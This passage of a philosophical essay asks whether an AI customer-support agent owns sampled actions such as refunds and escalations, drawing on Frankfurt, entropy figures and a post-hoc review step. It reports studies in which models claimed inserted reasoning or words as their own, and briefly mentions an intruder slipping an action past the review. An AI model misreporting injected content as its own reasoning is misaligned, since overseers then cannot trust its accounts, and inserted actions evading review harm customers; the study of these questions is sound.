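At T = 1, the support agent's three actions have an entropy of 0.83 in these units. A refund has a surprise of 0.41 and an escalation 1.41, so (S − H)/H is −0.51 for the refund and 0.69 for the escalation. If the same relationship held for the agent, its next token would be less certain after an escalation than after a refund, and the sampler would have more influence on what the agent wrote next. One unlikely draw could therefore make further unlikely draws more probable.

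β was strongly negative with chat formatting and close to zero without it. The negative value means that the network's predictions became more certain even after a token that was no more surprising than expected, which fits the idea that a chat model commits to its answer as it generates it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model returned to its usual preference after reading inserted text that argued against it, which is closer to correcting a mistake than greater uncertainty is. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 48.6 per cent of cases when the inserted text was reasoning. In about a quarter of the cases, it returned to its preference but still claimed the inserted reasoning as its own. A model can thus reject a line of thought that it treats as its own, much as a person can change her mind.

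These rates don't measure how often the support agent would correct an ordinary draw. The inserted passages contradicted a preference the model had expressed consistently, so the model would rarely have written them itself. In a quarter of its runs, the agent writes that the photographs are unclear, which gives it much less reason to reconsider than the inserted passages did.

### Endorsing a draw afterwards

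The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes how someone can own a motive she didn't choose. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he compares two drug addicts who can't resist their cravings. The unwilling addict doesn't want his craving to move him to act, and takes the drug against his will. The willing addict wants his craving to move him. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict has made the craving his own and may be responsible for taking the drug, although he couldn't have done otherwise.

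By analogy, an escalation that began as a random draw might become the agent's own if the agent identified with it. But the willing addict already endorses his craving when he acts, whereas the network can respond to a draw only afterwards. Later acceptance sometimes has a similar effect in law. If an employee signs a contract without authority and her employer knowingly accepts it, the contract generally binds the employer as if he had authorised it from the start, even though he didn't sign it. Likewise, if an agent reviewed its escalation and kept it, the decision to keep it could be the agent's own, even if nothing had chosen escalation over a refund.

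A network doesn't endorse a token just by continuing from it, because it continues from almost any text. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt says that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no inclination to change it. He adds that this satisfaction has to come from her understanding of her own state of mind. An agent that would have carried on in the same way whatever the sampler drew hasn't shown this understanding.

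If the agent kept some draws and rejected others for relevant reasons, that would be better evidence that it chooses its actions. For example, it could review each proposed action before the software carries it out, and draw again whenever it rejects one.

| Proposed action | Probability of the draw | Kept after review | Share of final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.665 | 98% | 78% |
| Escalate | 0.245 | 70% | 21% |
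| Ask | 0.090 | 10% | 1% |

The review nearly eliminates pointless questions, so the final actions reflect the agent's assessment more closely than the first draws did. If the review kept every action at the same rate, each action's share would stay the same and the review's approval would mean very little. The sampler also draws the result of the review, so chance still affects the final action unless the network is nearly certain which actions to keep.

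A serious objection is that the agent would treat an inserted action the same way. If an engineer typed the escalation into the agent's turn, the review would keep it 70 per cent of the time, and the network would explain it to the customer as it explains its own actions. The fact that the agent approves an action afterwards therefore can't show that the agent produced it.

One response is to accept that agents can own what others wrote for them. A minister who reads and delivers a speechwriter's draft is answerable for its claims. But the support agent would then also own anything an intruder inserted that the review failed to catch, which seems to attribute too much to the agent when the intruder knows how to get past the review.

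On a stricter view, an action is the agent's own only if the agent's own process produced it and the agent then kept it. An escalation that came from the sampler could meet this standard, even though the same escalation from an engineer could not. The difference would appear in the server's log but not in the network, which fits the view that the action belongs to the whole system. Lindsey's models would have failed the first requirement when they accepted "bread" as their own, because the experimenter had supplied both the word and the apparent intention to say it.
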